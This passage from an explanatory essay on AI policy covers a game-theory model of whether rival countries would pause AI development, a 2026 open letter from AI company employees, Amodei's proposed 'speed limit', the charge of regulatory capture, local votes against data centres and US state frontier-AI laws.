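where s is the chance that the country avoids catastrophe if it wins, and r is the same chance for its rival. Both are 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose the countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything (W = 1). If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 percent under one of the levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider. The model then gives these payoffs:

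| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | You race, rival pauses | You pause, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

For example, when C is 3, racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or 0.33.

In the top row, racing is always better for you, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, it is best to do whatever your rival does. In the bottom row, pausing is always better. A mutual pause becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6, and pausing becomes the best choice in every case when C reaches about 8.9.

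Someone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would probably put C well above 10. On that view, a selfish country should pause even if its rival doesn't. In the middle row, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 48 percent likely to pause, so inspections that raised that estimate from 40 to 60 percent would change its decision.

### Where the model may fail

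Countries are rarely equal, and a gap between them can undermine a pause. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and C is again 3. The leader does better by pausing whatever its rival does. But the country behind can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses, which makes racing worth the risk for it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion", and it resembles what American officials fear from China.

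The model also gives a country that pauses alone an 18 percent chance of beating an equal rival that races, which is generous. If pausing alone meant certain defeat, a mutual pause would still be stable once C reached about 2.3, but no value of C would make it worthwhile to pause while the rival raced. The danger would be 15 percent whether or not the country paused, so pausing would only give up its chance to win. Amodei opposes a halt for a similar reason, which is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

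This result depends heavily on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If leaders thought they could race just as fast with a 1 percent risk, a mutual pause would be stable only if C were at least about 38. They might still accept a pause if they believed the catastrophe would be extinction, but not if they expected a costly accident.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies in other ways. Real countries can change course as they learn more, and their politicians may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. More than two countries might also join the race, which Roussel and colleagues expect would make a pause harder. The model also leaves out the option of continuing with stricter safety rules, which American voters preferred to a temporary ban when the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) offered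 them both.

The paper argues that governments increasingly take loss of control seriously, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order and the international summits that followed. That order is no longer in force, so the trend can reverse. The paper's model shows that a moratorium can be compatible with self-interest, but it doesn't show that the US or Chinese government sees the risks in a way that would make one attractive.

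### Doubts inside the companies

Some of the people building advanced AI also want the option to slow down. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the American government. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives also signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

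The letter asks the government to work with other countries on technology and institutions for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. That made it easier to sign, because someone could think the current pace was fine and still want a way to change it later.

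Only a small share of employees signed the letter. By one count, 546 Anthropic employees had signed on the first day, about 10 percent of its staff, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's staff and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers or not got around to it. The letter is good evidence that concern is common among senior researchers, but it doesn't show what most employees think.

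Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling". In his view, engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it immediately. Jason Wolfe, a signatory who works at OpenAI, wrote that the public and policymakers can't democratically decide how fast AI should advance if they lack the information they need. An agreement between companies to slow down wouldn't provide that information unless it also required them to disclose what they were building.

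Amodei went further in two essays that autumn. In September, he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. In November, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and employee-like access to AI companies for evaluators. It would also let the government block risky training, and it would set a "speed limit" on AI building its own successors. Under that limit, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to slow the pace.

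Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked for mandatory testing as early as June, when he argued that a Trump executive order on AI didn't go far enough. He doesn't want a halt, partly because he thinks companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI czar, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. For example, a law requiring expensive tests would be a smaller burden for Anthropic than for a new company, and a speed limit on AI development could make it harder for rivals to catch up with the leader.

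*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had already told AI companies they could slow down without asking for anything in return. He would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue after a product harms them, than have the government approve models. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he says of the fear that AI could hurt people, "I think this is becoming a panic."

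His suspicion of the motive is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the proposals are bad. Anthropic could gain from a rule that also reduced the danger. Governments could limit the advantage the rule gives large companies by applying it only to the most powerful models and choosing inspectors independent of the industry. Product liability can't replace such a rule in every case. A court can make a company pay for a faulty medical device, but nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company might not have enough money to pay for even a much smaller disaster.

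Karpf also criticises Amodei. He agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The public seems to share that doubt, since few Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI.

Amodei's proposals are fairly close to the mandatory standards that most voters chose in AIPI's poll. They are further from public opinion on superintelligence, which most people want never built, or built only once it is confirmed safe. A 90-day wait ends even without that confirmation, unless the government uses its power to block the next model. The letter to the government would do even less, because it is a request for the means to slow down later, while most Americans already say AI is moving too fast. Neither proposal would let the public vote on whether to build superintelligence.

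### Data centres

Local opposition has stopped or changed some projects. In February 2026 the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a binding vote, and about 80 percent of voters overturned the decision, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through by then. In Ashville, also in Ohio, a similar majority overturned the village's agreement for two data centres and a gas power plant, also in a binding vote.

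Most of the 47 measures weren't about a particular project. Ten were advisory, and others set limits on size or imposed temporary bans. They drew about 260,000 votes in total, fewer than one for every 400 people who voted in the 2022 midterms, and 73 percent of those votes favoured restrictions. Residents had often forced a vote because they already objected to something, so the results may exaggerate opposition elsewhere. But 76 percent of voters in national exit polls also opposed a data centre in their own community. (NBC and CBS both report that figure, but American networks usually share an exit poll, so it may be one result published twice.)

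People oppose a data centre nearby more than they oppose data centres in general. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters in which 40 percent supported data centres across the country and 40 percent opposed them. Fifty-two percent opposed them in New Jersey, and 65 percent in their own town. A company turned away by one town may therefore find another that will accept it, or build abroad.

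Cancelled data centres could slow AI development if companies can't replace the lost capacity. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, citing the research service Heatmap Pro, reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Axios gives no total, and a count would be hard to interpret without the projects' sizes. Morgan Stanley analysts called public resistance an emerging "binding constraint", especially on building data centres.

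A rough calculation suggests how much difference this might make. Suppose the computing power available to AI companies doubles each year, and cancellations leave them 10 percent below where they would otherwise have been. They would reach any given level of computing power about eight weeks late:

log₂(1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.15 years

The delay to the most capable models could be even shorter, because a company short of computing power could keep training them and limit its customers' use instead. The delay would become more serious if cancellations kept growing, or if whole states and countries refused data centres. So far, opposition has clearly changed where companies build and probably raised their costs. It may have slowed the development of more capable AI a little, but there is no good evidence of a large delay.

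### Laws that passed and a ban that hasn't

States have done more than Congress to regulate the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and will require them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

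Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a developer was ignoring its own safety framework, a failure the company's published reports might not reveal.

These laws change the conditions under which companies develop more capable AI. They don't require anyone to prove that superintelligence is safe before building it, and they probably add little delay, since the leading companies already publish safety frameworks. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. The laws could have a larger effect later if a reported incident or a bad audit led a state to stop something.

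Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence before anyone builds it and pause other advanced AI development. A majority of likely voters supported it in a Data for Progress poll, but it has not become law and so has not slowed development. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would still restrict what the companies are trying to build, but it would face the same veto.

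Protests have had the least visible effect. A Fortune photograph shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall in October, before a council hearing on AI safety. Earlier in the year, students booed a graduation speaker in Florida for calling AI "the next Industrial Revolution", according to Axios. Protests like these can show politicians that people care, but neither led to a decision that slowed AI development. People who object to superintelligence usually have no local official to appeal to, unlike people fighting a data centre, who can ask their council to refuse a permit.

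### Weak, blocked or already met

One explanation for the gap between opinion and policy is that the opinion is weakly held. Most people agree that AI is moving too fast, but few care about this more than the cost of living, so a politician who ignores them loses few votes. In a January 2024 AIPI poll that Public Citizen cites, 76 percent of voters said they would prefer a candidate who supported regulating AI, but that doesn't mean they would vote against one who didn't.

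The data-centre votes count against this explanation if it means that people don't really hold the opinion. When voters could decide on data centres without choosing a party, most rejected them, usually by large margins. But data centres are visible, local and possibly expensive. Support for restrictions averaged 81 percent when voters were simply asked whether they wanted data centres, but only 51 percent in the five measures about planning procedures that didn't mention data centres. A referendum on superintelligence might produce a large majority for a ban, or it might show that many people hadn't made up their minds.

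Another explanation is that institutions block what people want. The United States has no national referendum, the president can veto a law, and each company fears that its rivals would continue if it stopped. Campaign money may also discourage legislators. This explanation is consistent with opposition having had the most effect where a town or state could act by itself. It doesn't account for why the public hasn't pushed politicians harder to remove those obstacles, which the shortage of single-issue voters explains.

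Regulation may also be giving people some of what they want, since many would accept more capable AI with good safeguards and the state laws are a step in that direction. But in March 2026, after California's law had taken effect, 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, a larger share than a year earlier. Most people want proof that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it, and none of the state laws requires that.

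Institutional obstacles and AI's low priority among voters probably explain more of the gap than regulation does, and they reinforce each other. Overriding a veto or negotiating with China takes years, and politicians are unlikely to make that effort for an issue that 3 percent of voters put first. Large job losses or a serious accident could quickly turn AI into an issue that decides elections, as rising electricity bills helped to do for data centres, and the obstacles would then matter less.
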